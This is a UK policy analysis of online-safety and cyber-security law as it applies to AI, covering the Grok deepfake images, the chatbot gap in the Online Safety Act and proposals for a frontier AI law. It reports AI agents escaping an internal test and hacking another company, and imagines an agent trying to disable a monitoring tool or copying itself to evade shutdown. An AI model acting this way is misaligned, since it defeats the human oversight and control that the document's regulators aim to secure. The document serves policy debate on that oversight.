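The Act applies to services with links to Britain, wherever the company has its headquarters. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), describes the two main groups. User-to-user services, such as social networks, forums and dating apps, let people share content with one another. Search services include Google and Bing. Pornography sites have a separate duty to check their users' ages.

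A company must first assess how its users might come across illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risk from content that could harm them. It must then take proportionate steps to reduce those risks. For illegal content, this means making users less likely to encounter it and removing it swiftly once the company knows about it. The strictest duties concern "priority" offences, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse. To protect children, the company must also deal with some material that is legal for adults, such as pornography and posts that promote eating disorders. The illegal-content duties took effect in March 2025 and the child-safety duties in July.

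Ofcom publishes codes of practice that describe how a company can comply. A company may choose other measures, but must then show that they meet its duties. Ofcom can update the codes without a new Act. In May 2026 it decided to add hash matching to the code on illegal content, as Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) explains. The technique turns a known image into a digital fingerprint, so software can recognise copies and stop people from sharing them. Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until 30 September to have it in place for intimate images, including sexual deepfakes, or to prove that they had other effective systems.

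Ofcom can compel companies to provide evidence, whereas AISI has no comparable way to make a frontier developer answer questions. Ofcom can demand documents, interview staff, watch a demonstration of an algorithm, audit a company, inspect its premises, and make it pay for an outside expert's report. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and another £30,000 for failing to answer a binding request for information.

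The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £50 million in qualifying revenue could be fined up to £18 million, and one with £5 billion up to £500 million. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block the site in Britain.

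### What enforcement has achieved

Ofcom (2026) reports that by January 2026 it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. One fine went to an AI "nudification" site, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, for lacking proper age checks. Pornography providers had introduced such checks, and services used to distribute child abuse images had adopted hash matching. Some high-risk sites had become unavailable in Britain. Ofcom listed their unavailability among the results of its work, whereas Jonathan Reynolds sees the same response from frontier developers as a reason not to legislate.

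The Act's effect on children is harder to see. In November 2026 the chair of the Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began. Wright replied that new harms might be appearing as fast as companies dealt with the old ones. Woods said enforcement was only beginning. Both had helped design the approach, and Wright admitted he was not an impartial observer.

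They also thought Ofcom could do more under the Act. Woods told the Communications and Digital Committee that the codes concentrate on removing illegal content and checking ages, both of which Parliament had specifically mentioned. Wright thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Collins argued that Ofcom was wrong to believe platforms had no duty to search for illegal content before anyone complained.

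In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a post on his internet law blog, Graham Smith (2026) writes that "no-one is happy" with the Act. Its supporters think Ofcom is too slow and cautious. Its critics complain that platforms remove too much lawful content, that age checks invade privacy and that the rules discourage small, low-risk forums. Some American politicians object that it reaches too far beyond Britain.

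Ofcom partly blames the slow pace on its legal duties to consult, collect good evidence and let companies respond. Smith thinks a scheme that required the regulator to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years. According to Woodhouse, the Act should be fully in operation by mid-2027, eight years after the white paper.

### How the Act reaches AI

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the bill was already well advanced. Parliament did not create a separate category for chatbots, so Ofcom had to explain how the existing categories applied to them. It did so in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), published that November. An American teenager had recently died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also created imitations of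 real people and dead children, including Molly Russell.

The letter explained that the Act treats AI-generated content that people share on a user-to-user service in the same way as anything else they share. A fraudster who posts a deepfake video on a social network therefore creates the same duties for the network as one who posts a genuine recording. Whether the Act covers the chatbot itself depends on how it works:

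| Type of chatbot | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Users can share its output with one another on the service, or use it in a group chat | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| Users build their own chatbots and offer them to others | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| It searches more than one website or database | Yes, as a search service |
| It can generate pornography but does none of the above | Only the duty to check ages applies |
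| It answers one user from its own model, without searching or producing pornography | No |

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirmed the gap in the last row and noted that only the government and Parliament could change Ofcom's powers.

The Act can cover a chatbot without covering all of its answers. Suppose a child asks a chatbot for advice on losing weight dangerously fast. If the chatbot finds its answer by searching several websites, the Act's rules on search results apply. If it writes the same advice from what it learned in training, and the child cannot share it on the service, the Act does not cover the answer. The child may be unable to tell how the chatbot produced it.

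The gap affects a popular product. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults and a larger share of children use chatbots, and that both groups use them for companionship. These figures include chatbots that the Act already covers, so they do not show how many children use the unregulated ones.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is available as a separate service and through an account on the social network X. In early January 2026, people reported that users were using the X account to make and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children.

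Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting its users. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom would examine whether X had assessed the risks properly, including before making significant changes to its service, whether it had tried to prevent illegal images from spreading and removed them quickly, and how it protected children. On 15 January X told Ofcom it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

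On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act generally covers such images only if users can share them on the service or the chatbot found them by searching. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of an image on X but not the creation of the same image in the separate service, even though the same company's technology could produce it in both places. Ofcom could still consider whether xAI had proper age checks, since the service might produce pornography. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, commented that making sense of Ofcom's decision took more than a superficial understanding of the Act.

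By October Ofcom had also found that some age-restricted pornography on X remained available to users who had not proved they were adults. This happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's safety, without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. On 14 October, when Ofcom last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it was still collecting evidence and had not decided whether X had broken the law.

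X changed Grok within two weeks of Ofcom's first contact, although Ofcom's investigation was slow. Ofcom may not have been the main cause of the change, since ministers and the public were also pressing the company. The fix to the age checks is better evidence of what the regulator can achieve, because X made it in direct response to something Ofcom had found.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Labour's manifesto sentence on AI also promised to ban the creation of sexual deepfakes. The Online Safety Act had already made it a crime to share such an image without consent, or to threaten to share it. But someone who made a fake nude of a colleague and kept it private might have committed no offence.

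Parliament closed this gap for images of adults through section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). Peter Kyle had refused to use this law to settle the copyright dispute, but ministers did add the deepfake ban to it, so the ban did not need its own bill. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had already campaigned for the ban in the Lords.

SCL's *This week's Techlaw round-up* (2026) explains that section 138 adds two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003: creating a purported intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, and asking someone else to create one. Parliament also extended the time limit for prosecutions, which helps victims who discover an image long after someone made it. Intimate images of children were already illegal, whether or not they were photographs.

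The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, but the new offences did not take effect immediately. On 5 January 2026, the day Ofcom contacted X, a peer asked about the delay. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), the justice minister Baroness Levitt said that ministers bring many criminal offences into force by regulation to allow time to manage their effects.

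Her colleague Alex Davies-Jones had signed the regulations by the time she answered on 19 January. Davies-Jones (2026) told the chair of the Commons Justice Committee about them on 15 January, in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, and mentioned intense public concern. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the offences into force on 6 February. The timing suggests the Grok scandal made ministers act sooner, though they might have chosen a similar date without it. The government had kept the promise in this half of the manifesto sentence within 20 months of making it.

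Parliament went further in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April. Osborne Clarke reports that the Act created offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child abuse material, which apply to companies as well as individuals. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of learning about them and to stop people uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

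### Bringing the other chatbots in

After the Grok scandal, Keir Starmer's government promised to make every chatbot provider comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers do this through secondary legislation. They may amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm to people in Britain from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

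The power covers any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if AI produces only a small part of what the service offers. Ministers could require providers to assess and reduce risks and to report child abuse material. They could also give Ofcom information and enforcement powers like those it has over social networks, and extend the rules to providers based abroad.

But the power covers only illegal content, so ministers cannot use it to extend the duties on legal content that harms children. It would cover a chatbot that encouraged a child to take her own life, because encouraging suicide is a crime, but it might not cover one that praised her for skipping meals. In July 2026 the government was considering other protections for under-18s, including compulsory breaks from chatbots and limits on the mental health advice they can give, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government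 announces social media curfews and anti addiction controls* (2026). The government expected to put the first regulations in that wider programme before Parliament by the end of the year.

Ministers have been slower with the power over illegal content, which they have had since 29 April. Parliament anticipated some delay and required them to report on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they put draft regulations before it first.

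On 8 December the government opened a consultation on which services to cover and what they should have to do. Ministers acknowledged in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) that two chatbots with similar risks could currently have different protections. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Parliament will therefore see a draft at least eight months after it granted the power, even though ministers had promised to move fast and did not need another Act.

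### One image, from complaint to penalty

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to a chatbot built into a social network. He asks it for a nude picture of her and posts the result. One of her friends sees the image and tells her.

Her first step is to report it to the network, which must make it easy to complain and must take illegal images down swiftly. If the image is already in a database of known intimate images, hash matching may help the network find other copies. Hash matching would not have stopped the first post, because it can only match images that have already been recorded.

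She can also go to the police. The man may have committed one offence by asking for or creating the image, and another by sharing it. Prosecutors would have to prove the case against him in a criminal court, which would not rule on whether the network had done enough to prevent the abuse.

Ofcom deals with that question, but it does not resolve individual complaints. It would use hers, together with others, to judge whether the network was protecting its users. If it suspected a wider failure, it could take the following steps:

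1. It asks the company for an explanation and decides whether to open an investigation.
2. It demands evidence, such as the risk assessment that the company made before adding the image generator and its records of complaints.
3. If the evidence points to a breach, it sends the company a provisional decision with its reasons.
4. The company responds, and Ofcom makes its final decision.
5. Ofcom can order the company to change its service and impose a fine.

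If the network had worldwide revenue of £2 billion, the fine could reach £200 million. The money would go to public funds rather than to the woman. The process could easily take more than a year. In the X case, Ofcom was still on the second step nine months after opening its investigation.

If the man instead uses a separate chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share images, he still commits a crime by creating the picture. But under the present rules, Ofcom could penalise the provider only for failing to check his age, even if he is plainly an adult and the harm is to his colleague. If he never shares the image, she may not discover that it exists. The planned regulations would not help her find it, but they could require the provider to make such images harder to produce.

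### What the Act does not touch

The Act deals with what people encounter or do on online services, so it leaves out most of what a frontier AI bill would cover:

- **Training.** A developer can train a more powerful model without making a risk assessment for Ofcom or telling it anything.
- **Internal use.** A company can use an unreleased model to write code or help design its successor, because neither activity exposes users of an online service to illegal content.
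- **Dangerous capabilities before release.** Ofcom cannot require a developer to test whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** When OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the danger came from their actions. The Act contains no duty to keep an AI system under human control.

Platforms must already update their risk assessments before making a significant change to their service, which could include launching a new image generator. But each company carries out its own assessment, and it has to check for risks such as illegal images, not for an AI model's ability to attack a power station.

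The power in section 248 might cover some dangerous uses of frontier models. Priority offences include terrorism, so ministers could perhaps require a provider to reduce the risk that its chatbot would help a terrorist. Rough describes the power as one to regulate AI safety, but its wording is much narrower. The power applies to internet services, and ministers probably could not use it to demand access to a model that a developer keeps in its own laboratory.

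Other laws come closer to regulating models themselves. The Information Commissioner's Office is investigating how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it, though only for breaches of data protection law. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Because that offence depends on what someone has adapted the model to do, it would not apply to a general-purpose model that was good at hacking, even if its developer had intended that.

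## Can the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill stand in for a frontier law?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill can stand in for a frontier law only to a limited extent. Its main purpose is to protect essential services, such as power, water and hospitals, from cyber attacks. In October 2026 the government proposed an AI clause that, on one critic's reading, would let ministers inspect AI companies and make them test their models. But the clause appears to apply to developers through their connection with an essential service, whereas Labour promised to regulate them because their models are powerful. Ministers would also write much of the detail later.

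### What the bill is for

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations) already cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. These operators must manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents to a regulator. Search engines, online marketplaces and cloud computing providers have similar duties.

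The 2018 rules left out many of the companies those operators depend on. One was Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals. The rules covered the hospitals but not Synnovis, and when criminals attacked it in June 2024, they disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and procedures.

Ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). As introduced, it would extend the rules to:

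- data centres above a certain size;
- medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT;
- companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use, for example by smart appliances;
- critical suppliers, which a regulator names one by one because their failure could disrupt an essential service.

An organisation that discovers a serious incident would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The duty would also cover some incidents that could have caused serious disruption but did not, such as a break-in that engineers discover before the intruder switches anything off.

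Ministers deliberately kept the bill's scope narrow. "We regulate only where we must," the minister told peers at second reading, according to Westminster Brief. Kanishka Narayan acknowledged to MPs that cyber attacks threatened the whole economy, but the government had chosen to focus on services whose failure could put lives at risk, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* records.

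Some AI companies would come under the bill for reasons unrelated to their models. Google sells cloud computing, so it already has duties to protect that service. The owner of a large British data centre would have to secure it against intruders, including when a developer was training a frontier model there, but neither duty requires anyone to find out what the model can do.

### How AI entered the bill

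Ministers first presented the bill as an update to cyber security law. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, on 12 October 2026 that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI risks. He wanted organisations to identify and report near misses, and to share lessons from AI incidents. He wrote that the country could not leave it to AI companies alone to judge the risks and keep them under control.

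He was thinking of more than ordinary hacking. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release for the announcement, lists loss of control among the risks. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent tries to turn off a monitoring tool that is slowing it down. An engineer notices and stops it. Nobody has attacked the company and the water is still running, so the company might not think it has anything to report. A near-miss rule could let a regulator learn about the fault before it causes damage somewhere else.

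The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Smith, quoted earlier, describes a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world. The two descriptions are compatible, because a government may need to examine a developer's model to find out why an incident happened. But a power that Parliament grants to investigate incidents could be broad enough for other uses.

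### How the clause would work

Ministers would need some link between the developer and an essential service. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, or built something on an open-weight one, Smith thinks the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The government's factsheet of 3 November describes the scope differently, so her reading is not settled.

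The bill's general test for critical suppliers, which is older than the AI clause, shows how such a link could arise. A regulator could designate a company that:

1. supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules cover;
2. relies on computer systems to supply them;
3. could disrupt the service if those systems failed, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

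According to Smith, once a developer was in scope, ministers could inspect the company, test its platforms and require it to test its own models. The three powers would produce different kinds of evidence. An inspector could look at how the company investigates unexpected behaviour. A government test would resemble AISI's present work, except that the developer could not simply decline. Requiring the company to run its own tests would take less government expertise, but officials would have to judge whether the tests were any good.

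Smith writes that ministers could impose sanctions on a company that refused. The bill as introduced sets its highest general fine at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the same scale applied, a developer with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million. Developers that withheld four models from AISI in September 2026 paid no fine.

Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, Telecompaper reports. They would probably have to settle practical questions, such as which incidents a company must report and what counts as an adequate test. A developer reading the clause today could not work out what compliance would cost.

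The government also proposed to limit international sharing of information to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This might reassure a developer worried about its secrets reaching a hostile government, though Britain could still share them with the American government.

### One developer inside and one outside

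An American developer might supply a model directly to a British electricity network. The model would run on the developer's servers and help engineers decide how to route power around faults. If an attacker took control of those servers, homes and hospitals could lose electricity. The regulator would have good grounds to designate the developer, and ministers could then use the AI powers.

A second developer has built a model that is much better at hacking. It sells the model to advertising agencies and uses a stronger version in its own laboratory abroad. No essential service relies on either version, so the critical supplier test would not apply. The second developer may be more dangerous than the first, but the bill would give ministers no obvious way to inspect it.

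Other cases are harder to place:

| Situation | Likely position under the general supplier test |
|---|---|
| A developer runs a model directly for a power company | Inside, if the regulator designates it |
| The model reaches the power company inside another firm's software | Doubtful, because the developer is an indirect supplier |
| The power company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers | Doubtful, though Smith thinks the developer could be inside |
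| A developer sells only to businesses outside the regulated sectors | Outside |
| A developer uses an unreleased model in its own laboratory | Outside |

The second case could be common, because many organisations buy AI as part of a larger product. Two peers, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones, tabled an amendment on a similar problem among digital and managed service providers. According to UK Parliament's amendment paper, it would have let regulators designate companies that supply these providers "through one or more intermediaries". A similar rule could cover a developer that has no contract with the regulated company, but it could also cover a great many ordinary software suppliers.

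### A power to shut systems down

Some members of both Houses wanted ministers to be able to act during an emergency as well as investigate afterwards. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP proposed for the Commons report stage in June, set out "last-resort powers". It would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in one, during an AI security or operational emergency.

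In September, peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The article also reports the objection that a kill switch would leave British firms just as dependent on foreign technology.

A shutdown power could be valuable if a harmful agent was running in a British data centre and its operator refused to stop it. It would be much less useful against an agent running in Virginia, or one that had already copied itself elsewhere. The same data centre might also host a hospital's records, and Sobel's wording allowed for this by letting ministers stop an AI system without closing the whole site.

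In October, the government announced emergency planning instead. Narayan said officials were working with AISI and the NCSC on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. They would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help those affected. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. A plan would help officials coordinate, but it would not give them the power to make a company turn off its system.

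### Risky suppliers

In August the government proposed its own changes to the bill, including a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Members of Parliament had already debated a related new clause on 16 June, which would have made ministers publish a review of the risks from regulated bodies under foreign state ownership or control (Hansard, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

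Baroness Lloyd, the minister, also tabled amendments to the part of the bill that lets the government give directions for national security. She wanted the summary of that part to refer to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

A purchasing ban would work differently from the AI clause because it would bind the British buyer. Ministers could stop a water company from using a foreign supplier's product without the supplier's cooperation. If the ban extended to AI models, it could keep an untrustworthy model out of the systems where a failure would do most harm. But it would not make the model safer for other users or give the government information about how the developer had built it.

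### Was the clause too broad and too late?

Smith's main complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government added it at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. On 12 October, two weeks before the debate, Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

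The rest of the bill had received much closer attention. MPs started to examine the bill line by line on 5 February, as recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026). Microsoft, Cloudflare and PauseAI sent written evidence that month, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In July, two Lords committees that check constitutional questions and ministers' powers published reports on the bill, which still did not include the October clause.

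Peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove ministers' power to change, through regulations, which subjects the government's reports on the law must cover. He was responding to a recommendation from the Lords committee on delegated powers, according to UK Parliament's amendment paper. A power to decide how Britain inspects AI companies matters far more than one over the contents of a report.

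The government can answer that AI is advancing quickly and that consultation will shape the details. This is a fair reason for leaving technical standards to regulations, which ministers can update without another Act. It is a weaker reason for leaving the scope open, because Parliament can usually accept or reject regulations but not amend them. Smith does overstate one point, because the bill began in the Commons and MPs must still consider any changes the Lords made. They could debate the AI clause then, though governments often allow only a few hours for this.

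### The reach over foreign companies

Smith accepts that AI risks are real and that governments should help reduce them, but she worries about losing access to the foreign models that Britain depends on. She gives the example of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, that was discovered in October using OpenAI's tools.

The government's work supports her point about dependence. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. He announced an urgent extension of the programme in the same statement as the possible new AI rules. A developer that withdrew from Britain could therefore weaken the defences ministers were trying to build.

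Such a withdrawal might be narrower than the one Jonathan Reynolds fears from a general frontier law. A developer could stop selling to power companies and hospitals but keep its other British customers. It would lose less income that way, so it might find the threat easier to carry out, and the services that most need good cyber defences would lose access first. But suppliers to essential services already expect security checks, and a developer may accept them to win a valuable contract.

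Ministers say the country must be able to understand and control the risks for itself, and they have not claimed that the concern is groundless. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said on 12 October. That statement is just about consistent with Reynolds's later rejection of compulsory testing if ministers think developers will tolerate checks on the models that run essential services but not on every frontier model.

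### Risks outside essential services

Supporters of a frontier law have the opposite complaint, that the bill covers too little. An attacker could use a powerful model to break into a hospital's systems even if the hospital had never bought any AI. The bill would require the hospital to defend itself and report the attack, but it would not require the model's developer to test for that danger or build adequate safeguards.

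The bill would also leave out most of what happens inside a developer's laboratory. If agents escaped from a test and attacked a company outside the regulated sectors, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, neither the developer nor the victim would clearly have to report it under the essential-services rules.

Several peers tried to clarify or change the bill's scope. Lord Birt proposed to include companies that create, distribute or support software, and Baroness Kidron tabled amendments to probe whether the bill covered large language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament. Birt's wording could have brought in many AI developers, but also thousands of firms with no connection to frontier risk. The bill would then have become a cyber security law for most of the software industry, much more than Labour had promised.

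Narayan defended the narrow scope by saying that the government needed assurance about the services whose failure would do most harm. Other businesses should protect themselves too, but the bill would not require them to. Judging services by the harm their failure would do is a sensible way to decide which companies need cyber security rules, but it does not help much in deciding which AI models are dangerous. A model's ability to attack a power station does not depend on whether a power station uses it.

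### Where the bill stands

The bill has been in Parliament for more than a year. The Commons completed its report stage and third reading on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee considered it on 1 and 3 September. The AI clause was due for debate at the Lords report stage on 26 October, and third reading followed on 2 November. In early December the bill was still awaiting royal assent.

After royal assent, the government would still have to consult and write the regulations before the AI powers came into use. The unused chatbot power in the Crime and Policing Act gives some idea of the possible delay. In the meantime, AISI will still depend on developers' consent, as it did for the tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon that Narayan announced in October.

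### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most benefits for people of working age. Officials took its online services down as a precaution. Two days later the department confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued, and the government said it had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

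Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attackers had used AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. Nobody had publicly named a suspect or a model.

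Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, but did not announce a change to the bill. As introduced, the bill does not treat government departments as operators of essential services, so the new duties would not have applied directly to the DWP. They could still apply to a managed service provider that ran some of the department's systems. Ministers address departments' cyber security mainly through the Government Cyber Action Plan, published in January 2026, in which the government admitted that its earlier approach to its own cyber security had failed.

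The DWP attack made AI-assisted hacking a more urgent political problem, but it is weak evidence for any particular AI law. Shortly beforehand, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in such attacks but stressed that they did not exploit new kinds of weakness. If the DWP attack was similar, ordinary security measures might have stopped it whichever model the attackers used. A frontier law would have helped only if a developer's tests or safeguards could have stopped the attackers from getting AI help.

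### A cyber measure that could become a first step

The AI clause has some of the features Peter Kyle wanted in 2024. If Smith is right about the powers, ministers could examine a developer without its consent, make it test a model and punish it for refusing. Regulations could also create Britain's first compulsory reporting of AI near misses. Officials would gain experience of regulating developers, which a later government could use to draft a broader law.

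Even a partial frontier law would have to apply to at least some developers because of what their models can do. The bill instead starts from the services Britain needs to keep running, and a developer becomes relevant when one of those services depends on its product. After the government had tabled the clause, the BIST Committee published a list of gaps that still included access to models.

For now the bill is best described as a cyber measure with an AI power attached. It could become a first step towards a frontier law if ministers used the regulations to require serious testing and Parliament later extended those duties beyond essential services. In October Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A developer whose model no essential service uses could still ignore that advice without breaking the proposed rules.

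## What should a British frontier law contain?

Most of the detailed proposals for a British frontier law would let the state examine the most capable models and stop dangerous ones. They differ on whether the law should cover a handful of developers or everybody who builds and uses AI, and on when the duties should begin. Peter Kyle's 2024 plan concentrated on testing, much of which takes place shortly before a model's release. But a law that applied only to releases would not have covered an incident in July 2026, when AI agents escaped the limits of an internal test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems.

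### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (BIST Committee) published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Five weeks earlier it had heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to the two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records. Its report lists ten gaps in British law:

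1. **Acceptable risk.** No law defines which harms a frontier model must not cause, or how likely they may be. A developer whose model can hack a company network decides for itself whether that is too dangerous to sell.
2. **Access to models.** AISI can examine a closed model before release only if the developer agrees.
3. **Independent verification.** A developer can make claims about its safeguards without letting an outsider check them.
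4. **Internal use and containment.** A company can train a model, test it and use it for its own research without meeting a legal standard for keeping it under control.
5. **Evidence before release.** A developer does not have to show that a model is safe before customers get it.
6. **Incident reporting.** A developer has no general duty to tell the government when a model does something dangerous.
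7. **Power to stop.** No authority has a general power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. **Irreversible release.** A company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.
9. **Liability and redress.** People whom a model harms may be unable to get compensation from the company that built it.
10. **Whistleblowers.** Employees who warn of a danger have too little protection.

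Some of these powers would be of little use without others. A regulator with access to a model could discover that it was dangerous, but would also need the power to stop the company from launching it. To know when to use that power, the regulator would need access, because otherwise it would have to trust the developer's own account or wait for an accident.

Both powers also depend on somebody deciding how much risk is too much. The committee gives that decision to the government, which answers to Parliament. Ministers may find this difficult. Breese reported in October that they were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address.

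The eighth gap is probably the hardest for Britain to close. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which cost little and are easy to adopt. A British law can set conditions for products sold in Britain, but ministers would have much less influence over a foreign company that lets anyone download its model for free. Parliament could regulate British businesses that host or use the model, but criminals would ignore those rules.

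### Five approaches and a separate regulator

The BIST Committee does not think frontier duties would be enough without other measures. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches;
- criminal offences for people who misuse models to cause harm;
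- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The general duty, like the duty of care in the Online Safety Act, would cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. But developers could not easily tell in advance how to satisfy it. Ofcom has spent years writing codes that explain to social networks how to comply with their duty, whereas frontier developers release new models every few months. Targeted rules are easier to follow but cover only the risks that ministers already know about, so there is a good case for having both.

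Digital rights and criminal law would address other problems, and neither would have much effect on how securely a company tests its next model. A right to redress could help the rejected job applicant whose case the developer's lawyers have passed on to the employer. A criminal offence would apply to someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

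The committee asks ministers for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. The committee's five approaches therefore do not all have to go into the same bill.

The committee also wants a regulator separate from AISI. The institute could then remain a research partner to developers while another body enforced the rules. But the regulator would need AISI's findings, and developers would know that anything they showed the institute might become evidence against them. Parliament could reduce this problem by specifying which findings AISI must pass on, such as those that cross a danger threshold. The two bodies would also compete for the same specialists, and the committee acknowledges that AISI's work depends on access to talent.

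### Duties for everyone who builds or uses AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began with how AI already affects people. Its summary describes sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that singles out workers for discipline without good cause, and facial recognition in public places. According to the UK Parliament transcript, a witness had told the committee that the government's planned frontier bill would be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

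On 14 September 2026, the committee proposed a single law for the whole AI supply chain. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The law would sort AI systems by risk, with light rules for uses such as shopping or planning a party. For high-risk systems, the company that built the underlying model, the firm that adapted it and the organisation that used it, such as a hospital, would each have to look for and reduce risks. Their duties would depend on their role and the seriousness of the danger. The committee thinks the EU's AI Act could be a useful starting point for these duties.

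Some high-risk systems would also need the regulator's approval before anyone could supply or use them. This would be a larger change than compulsory testing, because a developer that only has to submit to a test can still launch unless somebody has the power to stop it.

In *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Woollacott (2026) describes the proposed regulator as a single independent body that would oversee AI companies, monitor harms, write codes of practice and impose sanctions. It would also be the main place for people to raise concerns about AI. According to Rijo, it could take systems off the market.

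The committee's broad law would ban the development and supply of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those with "the capacity to evade effective human control". This is one of the strictest frontier measures anyone has proposed. A public consultation would settle the exact list of bans. The committee's summary mostly describes harms that are already happening, which support the supply-chain duties better than they support this ban.

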